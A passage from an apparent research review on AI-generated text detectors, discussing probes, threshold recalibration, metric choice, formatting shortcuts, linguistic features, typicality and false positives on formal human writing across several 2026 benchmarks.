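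Quaremba and colleagues offer a different account, suggesting that the model represents "machineness" in much the same way across domains, languages and tasks. They found that the directions the probes learned in layer 16 were very similar within each benchmark. The two accounts are compatible, since the shared direction could largely represent predictability. Quaremba and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a universal direction and that the directions they found may also reflect other properties of the texts.

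With only 10 to 100 labelled examples, probes also came close to their best in-domain AUROC, and their results varied less from sample to sample than RoBERTa's. Training takes one to three minutes on a single GPU. Someone with a small labelled sample from a new domain could therefore train a probe on it instead of relying on transfer.

Probes have less of an advantage on short texts. On arXiv abstracts cut to between 25 and 400 characters, with training and test texts of the same length, RoBERTa had a higher AUROC than the layer-averaged probe at nine of the 11 lengths. At 100 characters, RoBERTa scored 0.969 and the probe 0.908. Probes also require access to the scoring model's internal states, so that model has to be open. The model that generated the text can be closed, as with the GPT-4 text in the RAID tests.

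A larger uncertainty is how well the probes would do on a separately collected dataset. Quaremba and colleagues tested detectors on new domains, generators, languages and tasks, but each test stayed within one benchmark, whose compilers had prepared all the parts in similar ways. A probe could learn traces of that preparation in training and use them again in testing. RoBERTa could do the same and still did worse than Binoculars on new domains, so these traces cannot easily explain why the probes did better than RoBERTa. They could, however, make both look better than they would after a move between benchmarks, such as Sandhan and colleagues' move from RAID to M4. The probes learned only moderately similar directions on different benchmarks, which suggests that such a move would reduce their accuracy more than the changes tested so far.

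## How thresholds and metrics change the ranking

A detector can lose accuracy on a new benchmark because it can no longer tell human from machine text there, or because its scores have shifted while its threshold stayed the same. Anyone choosing a detector needs to know which happened, because a new threshold fixes only the second problem.

### Drift and overlap

Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In its home domain, human texts average 0 and machine texts average 3, so a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of human texts and 91% of machine texts. In one new domain, all scores rise by 1.5. In another, human scores rise by 1.5 and machine scores fall by 1.

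| Domain | Human average | Machine average | FPR | TPR | AUROC | TPR after resetting the FPR to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 3 | 5% | 91% | 0.98 | 91% |
| All scores rise | 1.5 | 4.5 | 44% | 99.8% | 0.98 | 91% |
| Scores overlap | 1.5 | 2 | 44% | 64% | 0.64 | 13% |

In the new domain where all scores rise together, the detector still ranks texts as well as before. Raising the threshold to 3.145 restores its performance, and the user can find that value using only human texts from that domain. Where human and machine scores overlap, the same change restores the false positive rate, but the detector misses 87% of machine texts, so the user needs a different detector. Human scores are identical in the two new domains, so to tell which problem they have, the user also needs some machine texts, which they can generate.

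Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) give real examples of both problems in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*. They tested three fine-tuned encoders on HuffPost articles and on articles that Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma wrote from the same headlines, all cut to about 150 words. Two encoders were trained on HC3 PLUS, which adds paraphrases, summaries and translations to HC3. The third was trained on a broader collection of web text, Reddit posts and the output of older generators. All three used a threshold of 0.5.

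| Encoder and training data | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, HC3 PLUS | 99.7% | 43.4% | 89% | 0.806 |
| RoBERTa, broader collection | 47.8% | 0.08% | 61% | 0.995 |
| DistilBERT, HC3 PLUS | 45.8% | 0.08% | 59% | 0.896 |

The RoBERTa trained on HC3 PLUS has by far the highest accuracy of the three detectors but the lowest AUROC. Much of its lead in accuracy comes from the test set having three machine texts for every human one, though with equal numbers it would still lead by 78% to 74%.

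AUROC equals the TPR averaged over every possible FPR, so it limits what a new threshold can achieve. If the RoBERTa trained on the broader collection caught less than 90% of machine texts at a 5% FPR, it would miss more than 10% at every lower FPR, and those misses alone would put its AUROC below 0.995. By similar arithmetic, the RoBERTa trained on HC3 PLUS could catch at most about 63% at the same FPR. Morloher and colleagues describe the HC3 PLUS model as fundamentally unable to separate the classes. That is too strong for an AUROC of 0.806, but no threshold would make this model the better choice.

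Low recall alone doesn't reliably show whether a detector ranks texts poorly or uses too strict a threshold. DistilBERT made almost the same errors as the RoBERTa trained on the broader collection, yet it ranked texts much less well. The same ambiguity applies to the 2% recall that Sandhan and colleagues found for Fast-DetectGPT on RAID. A threshold can also be too strict in one domain and too lenient in another. The broadly trained RoBERTa's threshold was too strict on news but too lenient on Wikipedia introductions, where it flagged 17% of human texts.

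Sometimes a detector's score ranks human text as more likely to be AI-written than AI text, as plain log-likelihood did with text from GPT-OSS-20B. On text from the larger GPT-OSS-120B, Tang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.783 for the same score. Reversing the score would correct the ranking for the smaller model but make it wrong for the larger one, so a user who doesn't know which model generated the text can't tell whether to reverse it.

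### Recalibrating on local human texts

Recalibration means choosing a new threshold from human texts in the domain where the detector will be used. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) uses the simplest rule, which sets the threshold so that no more than the target share of human scores lie above it. With 100 human texts and a 5% target, the threshold is the 95th lowest score.

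This rule is slightly too lenient. A new human text from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 101 places among the old scores, and six of those places are above the threshold, so the expected FPR is 5.9%. Conformal prediction, which Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, apply to text detectors, corrects for this. In the version used by Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, the position of the threshold among *m* sorted scores, for a target FPR of α, is

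$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. In the example, the threshold becomes the 96th score and the expected FPR is 5.0%. The formula also gives a minimum sample size, because the position cannot exceed *m*. A 5% target needs at least 19 human texts and a 1% target at least 99.

Those minimums are too small in practice because the expected FPR is an average over many possible samples, and each user has only one. Janga and Zhan repeatedly sampled human passages of 50 tokens each and measured the FPR of the threshold set from each sample. The table shows the range that contained 95% of the results for a target FPR of 5%.

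| Human passages | Log-likelihood | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3–10.1% | 0.3–10.4% |
| 100 | 1.9–9.8% | 1.9–10.2% |
| 200 | 3.1–8.5% | 2.7–7.4% |
| 1,000 | 4.2–6.4% | 3.7–5.9% |

A school with 200 old essays could therefore aim for a 5% FPR and get 3% or 8%. The passages used to set the threshold also have to match the texts being checked. A single log-likelihood threshold set on a mixture of Wikipedia, news and product reviews gave an overall FPR close to 5%, but 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* sets a separate threshold for each domain in RAID to avoid this, and reports the FPR on the test texts alongside the TPR.

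### Short texts

A threshold can stop fitting even within one domain if the texts become shorter. Many scores are averages over tokens, and an average over fewer tokens varies more. If the mean human score stays the same, Janga and Zhan show that a threshold set on texts of $n_0$ tokens has this FPR on texts of *n* tokens:

$$\text{FPR}(n)=1-\Phi\left(z\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the number of standard deviations the threshold originally was above the human mean (2.33 for a 1% FPR). Halving the length raises the FPR from 1% to 5.0%, and halving it again raises it to 12.2%.

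They compared this prediction with two unsupervised scores. The table first shows the false positive rate (FPR) at each length, using a single threshold set to give a 5% FPR at 200 tokens. It then shows the true positive rate (TPR), using a separate threshold for each length, set to give a 5% FPR at that length.

| Tokens | Binoculars, FPR | Binoculars, TPR | Log-likelihood, FPR | Log-likelihood, TPR |
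|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% | 3.5% | 9.7% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% | 5.8% | 36.3% |

Binoculars flags far more short human texts, roughly as the formula predicts. Log-likelihood flags fewer, because the scoring model has little context, which makes human texts less predictable and moves their scores away from the threshold. Using a separate threshold for each length brings the average FPR back to 5% for both detectors, but short texts still provide less evidence. At 10 tokens, log-likelihood catches less than 5% of machine texts, which is worse than flagging 5% of texts at random.

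The researchers therefore have the detector give no classification wherever its true positive rate (TPR) is too low. If the minimum TPR is 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens meets it. They estimate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to reach a TPR of 80%.

### A supervised detector with a fixed threshold

A user who does not recalibrate a detector has to use a threshold set on other data. Mady, Reschke and Schuller (2026) tested this situation in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* by choosing one threshold per detector on held-out texts from HC3 PLUS and keeping it for every other dataset.

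Their own detector adds 30 measured features, such as readability, vocabulary and perplexity, to an encoder's representation of the text. A small network sets the weight of each feature for each text. The researchers report balanced accuracy, also called average recall.

A plain RoBERTa encoder reached 99.5% on familiar questions and answers but averaged 77.9% over M4's five English domains. The best detector, DeBERTa with the added features, reached 99.6% on the familiar texts and 85.97% on M4's pooled English texts. In a separate comparison of averages over the M4 domains, the DeBERTa detector scored 84.5%, Fast-DetectGPT 77.3% and log-rank 73.2%.

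This result suggests that unsupervised scores do not always transfer better. The abstract presents the 7.22-point lead over Fast-DetectGPT as the largest, but it is the smallest of those listed. The detector averaged 83.15% over five training runs, which would reduce the lead to 5.9 points. Balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold also falls both when scores shift relative to the threshold and when human and AI scores overlap, so Fast-DetectGPT may have ranked M4's texts better than its 77.3% suggests.

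The added features contributed only part of the improvement. They raised BERT's average on M4 from 79.6% to 81.9%, and removing any one category of features from the best detector lowered its score by at most 1.65 points.

RoBERTa and BERT also produced false positives on different kinds of text, which the averages don't show. RoBERTa flagged 46% of the human-written Reddit answers in M4 but none of the human-written arXiv abstracts, while BERT flagged 1% of the answers and 41% of the abstracts. Both detectors' thresholds had worked well on HC3 PLUS. The best detector on M4 was not the best on the broader collection that Morloher and colleagues used for training. There it had an AUROC of 0.815 and flagged 44% of human texts, while plain BERT had an AUROC of 0.876.

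### Eight languages under one threshold

*DetectRL-X*, from May 2026, also sets thresholds on training data, for both unsupervised scores and trained classifiers. Its texts cover eight languages, six domains and four generators: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max. It can therefore test an unsupervised score on generators other than those used to fit its threshold.

Each cell in the table gives two macro F1 scores. The first uses the threshold that maximises the difference between TPR and FPR on the training data, and the second uses the threshold that gives a 1% FPR on the same data. A detector that flagged nothing would score 33.3%. GECScore compares a text with a grammatically corrected version of itself.

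| Detector | Familiar sources | Unseen domains | Unseen generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa (trained) | 99.96 / 99.50 | 96.04 / 90.87 | 99.33 / 99.15 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (trained) | 99.95 / 99.50 | 94.76 / 84.99 | 99.19 / 99.10 |
| GECScore | 83.22 / 61.74 | 81.69 / 66.17 | 83.28 / 61.66 |
| Binoculars | 75.87 / 59.75 | 75.54 / 58.37 | 75.87 / 59.75 |
| Log-likelihood | 66.89 / 38.09 | 64.76 / 41.17 | 65.96 / 38.08 |
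| Fast-DetectGPT | 54.22 / 42.43 | 53.69 / 43.06 | 54.10 / 42.45 |

The unsupervised scores hardly change from one column to the next, so their thresholds transfer well. But these scores are much less accurate than the two trained encoders in every column.

The choice of metric changes two other conclusions. On familiar sources, log-likelihood scores about 13 points higher than Fast-DetectGPT with the first threshold but 4 points lower with the stricter one. XLM-RoBERTa loses 5 points on unseen domains with the first threshold and 15 with the stricter one. Both encoders lose less than a point on unseen generators with either threshold, which agrees with the earlier evidence that new domains are harder.

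Using one threshold for eight languages puts the unsupervised detectors at a disadvantage, because typical scores for human text can differ between languages, much as they do between Wikipedia and news. But this does not explain all of their weakness. On the English texts alone, Tang and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.684 for Binoculars and 0.694 for Fast-DetectGPT. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so these results show that scores for human and AI-written text overlap even within one language.

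### Rankings at different false-positive rates

*C-HAT-Bench*, the Chinese benchmark from September 2026, compares detectors at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%. It includes texts that a model continued from a human opening, human texts that a model partly filled in or rewrote, and texts that a model wrote from prompts of varying detail. The stronger unsupervised detectors kept a fairly stable pattern across the three FPRs, while the ranking of supervised detectors changed with how people had used the model.

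The same contrast appears in AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, so thresholds are not the main cause. SpecDetect, which measures fluctuations in token log-probabilities, was the best unsupervised detector in all 11 conditions. The order of two supervised detectors, however, reversed between conditions. On texts generated from a topic alone, a classifier built on BLOOMZ-3B had an AUROC of 0.998 and ReMoDetect, which is based on a reward model, had 0.879. On deeply rewritten human texts, ReMoDetect had the higher AUROC, at 0.800 compared with 0.634. The supervised detectors were used as released by different teams, which had trained them on different data, and this may explain much of the inconsistency.

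Allowing a higher false positive rate (FPR) had a limited benefit. On texts whose last 15–35% came from a model, SpecDetect's accuracy rose from 56.4% at a 1% FPR to 65.7% at 10%. This gain required wrongly flagging ten times as many human texts, and the detector's scores for human and partly model-written texts overlapped as much as before.

The benchmark also reports accuracy across domains, with each threshold chosen on labelled texts from the test set. A detector trained on news averaged 87.5% on the other four domains, and one trained on questions and answers averaged 79.9%. These figures show how accurate a detector could be with a well-chosen threshold, so they are not comparable with Mady and colleagues' results, which used a fixed one.

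### Editing human texts as well

Robustness tests usually edit only the machine texts, but people also correct, reformat and paraphrase their own writing. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, October 2026) applied the same edits to human and machine texts from RAID and DetectRL and tested nine detectors on them.

Editing only the machine texts raised AUROC in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and edit, and 31 of those gains were statistically significant. No significant gain remained when the human texts were edited too. In the first case, the detectors had partly been responding to traces of editing, which only the machine texts contained. At thresholds that flagged 1% of unedited human texts, some detectors flagged nearly all human texts after certain edits.

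AUROC and recall can move in opposite directions. After Shill and Nandi paraphrased the machine texts, Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but its recall at a 1% FPR fell from 74% to 68%. Paraphrasing had made the machine scores more alike, so fewer were low enough to mix with the human scores, but fewer also passed a strict threshold.

The model that generated the text affected eight of the nine detectors more than any edit did. Binoculars' AUROC was 0.570 lower on randomly sampled text from MPT (0.430) than on text from ChatGPT (1.000), whereas the most damaging edit lowered it by 0.181. Text length also had large effects. When texts shrank to 50 words, the recall of RADAR, which was trained against a paraphraser, rose from 24% to 74%, but this was not a real improvement because RADAR also flagged 61% of human texts of that length.

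Shill and Nandi also found that in two of DetectRL's prepared subsets, about a third of the records labelled human contain machine text. No detector could have an AUROC near 1 on such labels, so RoBERTa and the linear probes probably achieved their near-perfect DetectRL results on correctly labelled texts.

### What a fair comparison should report

Three sets of figures together can distinguish drift from overlap:

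| Figure | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | None | How well the detector ranks texts in the new domain |
| TPR at a 1% or 5% FPR | Reset on human texts from the new domain | What the detector can catch after recalibration |
| TPR and FPR | Fixed in the original domain | What a user gets without recalibration |

If the detector does well on the first two and badly on the third, it needs a new threshold. If its recall is still poor after recalibration, it needs to be replaced or given longer texts. A single accuracy or F1 figure cannot support either conclusion, especially when the publication does not report which texts were used to set the threshold.

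Reports should give each figure separately for every domain, generator and range of text lengths, since the pooled results above combined FPRs as different as 0.8% and 13.2% into an average near 5%. Shill and Nandi also recommend reporting the FPR on edited human texts and giving confidence intervals. The intervals matter most at strict thresholds, because in a test with only 100 human texts, a second false positive raises the measured FPR from 1% to 2%.

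## Which signals carry over to unfamiliar text

When human and machine scores overlap in a new domain, what the detector measures doesn't separate the two kinds of text there. One explanation is that detectors learn quirks of their training data, such as its formatting, that are absent or different elsewhere. Another is that they mostly measure typicality, meaning how predictable a text is to a language model. Pretrained models already encode typicality, so on this view training on labelled texts amplifies that signal and adds little else that transfers.

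Cleaner datasets would remove quirks, but a detector based on typicality would still flag people who write predictably.

### Thirty linguistic features

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) looked for quirks using interpretable features. They measured 38 properties of each text, including vocabulary variety, grammatical errors and number of paragraphs, and kept the best 30 for each of two datasets. One dataset, PAN-CLEF, is from a 2025 competition and contains essays, news and fiction. The other is from the COLING competition in which most test texts came from unfamiliar sources.

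They trained four classifiers on each dataset: logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with the widest possible gap, and two tree-based methods, random forest and XGBoost. The table gives the F1 score for the machine class. The last row is the score a program would get by flagging every text, calculated from the share of machine texts in each test.

| Classifier | PAN-CLEF, trained on PAN-CLEF | COLING, trained on PAN-CLEF | COLING, trained on COLING | PAN-CLEF, trained on COLING |
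|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.9734 | 0.7659 | 0.7679 | 0.7805 |
| XGBoost | 0.9694 | 0.6723 | 0.7853 | 0.7856 |
| Random forest | 0.9582 | 0.7486 | 0.8025 | 0.7995 |
| Logistic regression | 0.9548 | 0.7653 | 0.7550 | 0.8284 |
| Flagging every text | 0.784 | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.784 |

Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that tree-based classifiers score higher in-domain, while linear classifiers, in which they include the SVM, generalise more reliably. Of the linear classifiers, only logistic regression fits this pattern. It had the lowest in-domain score on both datasets, but it had the best transfer score from COLING and came within 0.001 of the best from PAN-CLEF. The SVM had the highest in-domain score on PAN-CLEF and the worst transfer score from COLING.

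On COLING, every classifier trained on PAN-CLEF scored lower than a detector that flags every text. Training on COLING itself helped little. The random forest scored best, at 0.8025, but the researchers' error counts show that it flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, an FPR of 74%. They rank this score seventh in the competition, but the organisers used macro F1, which also counts performance on human texts. The same error counts give a macro F1 of about 0.61, well below the organisers' baseline of 0.734. These features barely separate human from machine text in COLING, so the PAN-CLEF classifiers' low scores there are weak evidence about transfer.

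The Ghostbuster dataset, which the researchers used only for testing, contains student essays, news and creative writing. The best PAN-CLEF classifier, an SVM, had an average F1 of 0.640 on it, and the best COLING classifier had 0.786. Combining all four classifiers raised these scores to 0.946 and 0.871. The PAN-CLEF gain of 0.31 is very large for classifiers that share the same features. The researchers had selected the SVM for its in-domain score, and at least one of the other three classifiers probably did much better on Ghostbuster.

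Results on recent generators also varied. The PAN-CLEF classifier missed 23.3% of GPT-5.2's texts but under 1% of those by DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The COLING classifier missed 3.4% of GPT-5.2's texts and 18.4% of Gemini's, but it also flagged most human texts, so its low miss rates are weak evidence that it can distinguish AI text from human text.

### Dividing a verdict among features with SHAP

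Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to find out what the classifiers had learned. SHAP divides a prediction among the features behind it. It starts from the classifier's average output and introduces the text's feature values one at a time. A feature's SHAP value is the change in output when its value is introduced, averaged over every possible order.

Suppose a classifier uses only paragraph count and compressibility, and its average output is 0.5. For one text, the output is 0.7 given the paragraph count alone, 0.6 given the compressibility alone and 0.9 given both. The paragraph count adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.25. Compressibility adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.4, which is the full rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

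In the PAN-CLEF classifier, the most influential feature was the diversity of parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. In the COLING classifier, it was the paragraph count, followed by how much the program gzip could compress the text. Pudasaini and colleagues argue that a real signature of machine authorship would matter equally in both datasets, so the classifiers must have learned traits specific to the dataset each was trained on.

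Part of the difference may come from how they calculated the features. They define part-of-speech diversity as an entropy, but its average is about 2.3 in PAN-CLEF, 12 in COLING and 13 in Ghostbuster. An entropy of 12 bits would require about 4,000 equally common parts of speech, but standard systems distinguish a few dozen at most. The two larger figures look like counts of the different parts of speech in a text. If the classifiers used these values, part-of-speech diversity, the most important feature in PAN-CLEF, measured something different in the other two datasets, and transfer would have failed even if the writing had been the same.

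### Line breaks as a shortcut

There is stronger evidence that paragraph count is a quirk. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten sets of scientific texts using 27 surface features, such as sentence length and punctuation, that don't depend on which words appear. Logistic regression on these features had a macro F1 of 0.951 to 0.997 on three sets of arXiv abstracts, from M4 and two later collections built on it.

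Line breaks were the best clue, because the human abstracts had kept those of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, while the generators had returned unbroken blocks of text. In one of the three sets, checking for a double space correctly classified 99% of abstracts. Formatting may therefore partly explain the perfect accuracy that Wang and colleagues reported for an encoder on M4's arXiv abstracts.

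The COLING data belong to the same family of collections. Pudasaini and colleagues count each stretch of text between line breaks as a paragraph. The human texts that their COLING classifier recognised had a median of 212 words and 17 of these paragraphs, or about 12 words per paragraph, which is the length of a wrapped line.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy then reformatted machine abstracts without changing any words. One version had the line breaks and spacing typical of the human texts, and a control version had formatting typical of the machine texts. On the arXiv sets, the human formatting reversed 42% to 58% more of the correct classifications made by a public RoBERTa detector trained on HC3 than the control did. RADAR's scores hardly changed.

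Learning this shortcut makes a detector more accurate in its training domain but causes it to fail on text without the formatting difference. After training on the unchanged arXiv abstracts, a RoBERTa encoder had an in-domain macro F1 of at least 0.995. On four sets without the formatting difference, it scored 0.333, the same as giving every text one label. Standardising the formatting before training lowered the in-domain score by 0.225 on average but raised the score on those four sets to 0.652. DeBERTa never learned the shortcut because its tokenizer discards line breaks.

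However, formatting explains only some failures. Over all ten sets, standardising it raised RoBERTa's mean F1 on unfamiliar sets from 0.662 to 0.692, while its in-domain mean was still 0.907. The strength of the formatting clue in a set also did not predict how badly detectors trained on that set transferred. Other quirks are harder to remove. *Human Texts Are Outliers* suggests, for example, that a classifier can memorise the particular human writers in its training set.

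### Which features of style transfer

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) removed headings, bullet points, stock openings such as "Certainly!" and other obvious clues before training. Seven open models wrote abstracts, news, reviews and answers from six kinds of prompt, and the researchers trained two encoders separately on each combination. In-domain accuracy was nearly perfect, but even after this cleaning, detectors trained on abstracts were as little as 57% accurate on news.

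The researchers looked for the cause among 80 linguistic features. For each feature, they measured how much the difference between human and machine texts changed from the training set to the test set, and correlated this change with accuracy. When the generator changed, the strongest correlation for DeBERTa was with past-tense verbs (0.416), and for RoBERTa with the pronoun "it" (0.385). When the domain changed, the strongest correlation for both models was with passive voice (about 0.29). After they corrected for testing many features at once, no correlation remained significant for new domains.

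Individual features could still affect transfer despite this null result, because the method can only find features that explain why transfer works better in one direction than in the other. The measured change in a feature switches sign when the training and test sets swap places. If that change hurt transfer equally in both directions, the correlation would be zero no matter how much accuracy fell.

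By removing features and retraining, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, did find a group that transfers. They extended MAGE to 30 generators, measured 284 features and trained a linear SVM. Only three of the features describe lexical richness:

- the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words;
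- lexical density, the share of words that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs;
- the number of words in a text that occur nowhere else in the same part of the dataset (its training, validation or test texts).

The table shows macro F1 on familiar sources and on four new domains with text by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol, neither of which was in the training data.

| Detector | Familiar sources | New domains and generators |
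|---|---|---|
| SVM, all 284 features | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| SVM without lexical richness | 68.9% | 57.5% |
| SVM, lexical richness only | 78.0% | 89.4% |
| Longformer | 90.7% | 70.3% |

The other 281 features improved the SVM on familiar sources but made it worse on new ones, so here better in-domain accuracy did come with worse transfer. The comparison with Longformer is weaker evidence of this tradeoff. Longformer's AUROC on the new sources was 0.892, slightly above the full SVM's 0.883, so its low F1 mostly reflects a badly placed threshold.

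When El Attar and colleagues left out one of MAGE's ten domains at a time, removing lexical richness lowered F1 on every domain by 2 to 28 percentage points. But the left-out domains varied greatly in difficulty. With all its features, the SVM scored 97.9% on news written by GPT-4 and 48.8% on dialogues written by the same model.

The rare-word count is also a reason to doubt how well these results would hold in practice. It depends on the other texts in the test set, so a teacher with a single essay could not calculate it. The way the dataset was built could also lower the count for machine texts. Several generators continued the same human openings, so an unusual word that suited one opening could recur in several machine texts and no longer count as rare.

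The type-token ratio is not consistently higher or lower for machine text either. In Pudasaini and colleagues' averages, it was higher than for human text in PAN-CLEF (0.590 against 0.555), lower in COLING (0.608 against 0.626) and equal in Ghostbuster. Text length may explain part of this, since longer texts repeat more words. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports stable features for text that AI writes but not for text that it edits.

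### Typicality before and after training

Alexander Smirnov makes the case for typicality in *Amplifying, Not Learning*. An encoder represents each text as a vector. According to Smirnov, one direction in this vector space, the typicality axis, orders texts by how predictable they are even before the encoder is trained as a detector. Training it to detect machine text then increases the differences along this axis and adds other features.

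To separate these contributions, Smirnov splits a text's vector *h* in two, using a vector *d* of length 1 that points along the axis:

$$h=(h\cdot d)\,d+h_{\perp}$$

The first term is the inherited part, and $h_{\perp}$ is the residual, perpendicular to the axis. If *d* is (0.8, 0.6) and a text has the vector (3, 1), its position on the axis is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. The inherited part is 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.4, 1.8), which leaves a residual of (0.6, −0.8).

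On generators absent from training, the inherited part had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86 across tests, while the residual had only 0.55 to 0.60. Apart from the stretching, training therefore added little that helped on new generators. A Chinese detector showed a similar gap, with 0.825 for the inherited part and 0.648 for the residual. On Python code the residual also transferred to some extent, reaching 0.73, compared with 0.994 for the inherited part.

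Linear probes on unchanged encoders give another estimate of how much of a detector's performance is inherited from the encoder. On new generators, a probe had an AUROC of 0.752, and the fully trained detector had 0.831 with the same training data, so the probe achieved about three-quarters of the full detector's improvement over chance. Full training did better than probing with four of the five kinds of encoder tested.

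The paper also reports that a probe trained on 25 labelled texts per class reached 0.893, compared with 0.831 for a detector trained on about 30,000 texts. But an appendix describes the probe's training texts as "target labels", which suggests that they came from the generators in the test. If so, the probe was trained on text from the generators it had to detect, and the other detector was not. The result shows that a user can adapt a probe to a new generator with few labelled texts, but the comparison on equal data is the better guide to transfer.

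### Changing a text's predictability

Smirnov also changed the predictability of texts directly by raising the generator's temperature, after which 86 of 100 machine texts that an encoder had caught passed as human. The average score fell from 0.92 at low temperature to 0.07 at high. Extremely high temperatures made the text incoherent, and the detector began to flag it again.

Scores for human texts moved in the opposite direction. Correcting the grammar of essays by non-native speakers raised their estimated probability of being machine-written by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the rise for fluent writers. Editing clean newspaper articles had almost no effect, so editing alone does not explain the rise.

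In a third experiment, Smirnov compared human and machine texts with similar positions on the typicality axis. The detector's AUROC on new generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58, as expected if it relied mostly on typicality. Its AUROC on familiar news sources stayed at 0.99, so the detector had learned other clues there.

This experiment is weaker evidence than the other two. A text's position on the axis had an absolute correlation of 0.94 with the detector's score. Matching texts on position therefore nearly matches them on score, which would lower the AUROC whatever the axis represents. Smirnov replies that the direction of the axis is almost unrelated to that of the detector's decision, but two different directions can still give similar rankings of texts. The drop also did not recur in Chinese or in code.

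It is also unclear whether the axis measures predictability in the usual sense. The AUROC fell only to 0.83 when human and machine texts were matched on perplexity under a separate language model. For commercial generators from 2025, between 87% and 98% of machine texts had lower perplexity than the median newspaper article. Yet the axis of the untrained encoders separated these texts from newspaper articles with an AUROC of only 0.25 to 0.50, so it tended to place the newspaper articles nearer the machine end. The axis therefore transfers among generators from the same period as the training data but not reliably to later ones.

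The axis may partly represent formality. One way Smirnov estimates the axis is to subtract the average vector of HC3's human answers from the average for machine text. Most of those human answers come from Reddit, so the difference would reflect formality as well as authorship. Across 16 pretrained models, the directions for typicality and formality were also closely aligned, with an average cosine of about 0.8. A detector that relied on formality would fit both explanations, because it would use a property that pretraining encodes to reproduce a quirk of the human training texts. The same uncertainty applies to the direction that Quaremba and colleagues' linear probes shared across domains and tasks.

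### False positives on formal prose

If typicality transfers, detectors will tend to flag people who write in a polished and predictable way. Smirnov gave an encoder 600 formal essays by native English-speaking students, and it rated the median essay 99.5% likely to be machine-written. The median for 90 machine texts generated at high temperature was 10.5%, but few people use such settings, so this comparison exaggerates the problem.

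The false positive rate depends heavily on the threshold. At its default threshold, the detector flagged 70% of the essays and 33.5% of articles from the *New York Times*. With a target false positive rate of 1%, it still flagged 40% of the essays. It flagged 5.5% of the essays at a threshold that caught 90% of machine text from familiar sources.

Detectors need a more lenient threshold to catch text from unfamiliar generators. To detect 90% of that text, one encoder had to flag 69% of formal human writing from other collections, compared with only 13% within the same domain. Detectors also differed greatly. Smirnov set eight of them to flag 5% of informal human texts. Four then flagged 71% to 98% of the formal essays, while the other four flagged 2% to 12%.

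Earlier concern about predictable writing focused on non-native speakers. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) reports that Liang and colleagues found unusually low perplexity in the English-exam essays that all seven detectors flagged. It also describes a study that separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones almost perfectly and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Smirnov's results are closer to that second study. At a threshold that caught 90% of familiar machine text, his detector flagged about 0.1% of non-native essays, 8% of formal native essays and 7% of arXiv abstracts. These findings can all be correct because the detectors, thresholds and essays differed. Low perplexity can come from a limited vocabulary or from polished prose.

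### Fairness and transfer across 56 detectors

Smirnov compared 56 detectors to see whether those that work on new generators are also the ones that flag formal writing. Detectors with higher AUROC on new generators tended to be less fair to formal writers, with a Spearman correlation of −0.85 between the two measures (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). No detector reached the chosen standard on both.

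However, the comparison leaves out 20 detectors that were weak on both measures, which makes the correlation more negative. For example, if equal numbers of detectors are good at both fairness and transfer, good only at fairness, good only at transfer, and good at neither, the two qualities are uncorrelated. Removing the last group produces a correlation of −0.5.

No detector was both fair and general. Leaving out weak detectors cannot explain this result, but it does depend on the fairness cut-off. A detector from the company Fakespot had an AUROC of 0.995 on new generators and a fairness score of 0.4955, just below the required 0.5. With a slightly lower cut-off, it would have counted as both fair and general.

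### Attempts to remove the bias

Smirnov tried six families of remedies, and none lowered false positives on formal writing while keeping accuracy on both familiar and new generators. Some preserved transfer to new generators but did not remove the bias against formal writing. LEACE, a method that erases a chosen direction from a model's vectors, almost completely removed the typicality axis, but the share of formal essays flagged rose by 11 percentage points at a threshold that caught 90% of machine text.

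Other remedies made transfer worse. One penalized the detector during training when its scores followed predictability. As the penalty increased, one encoder's AUROC on text from other language models fell from 0.94 to 0.21, and another encoder's false positive rate on formal essays rose from 40% to 98%. A stacked ensemble of eight detectors also did worse than the best single detector, wrongly flagging 19.8% of the essays compared with 7.6%.

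Subtracting part of the typicality component from each text's vector had mixed results. On newspaper articles, it raised one public detector's TPR at an FPR of 1% from 0% to 90.4%. But it did not improve the ranking of texts from new generators, and on commercial generators from 2025 it lowered the TPR from 81.8% to 74.1%.

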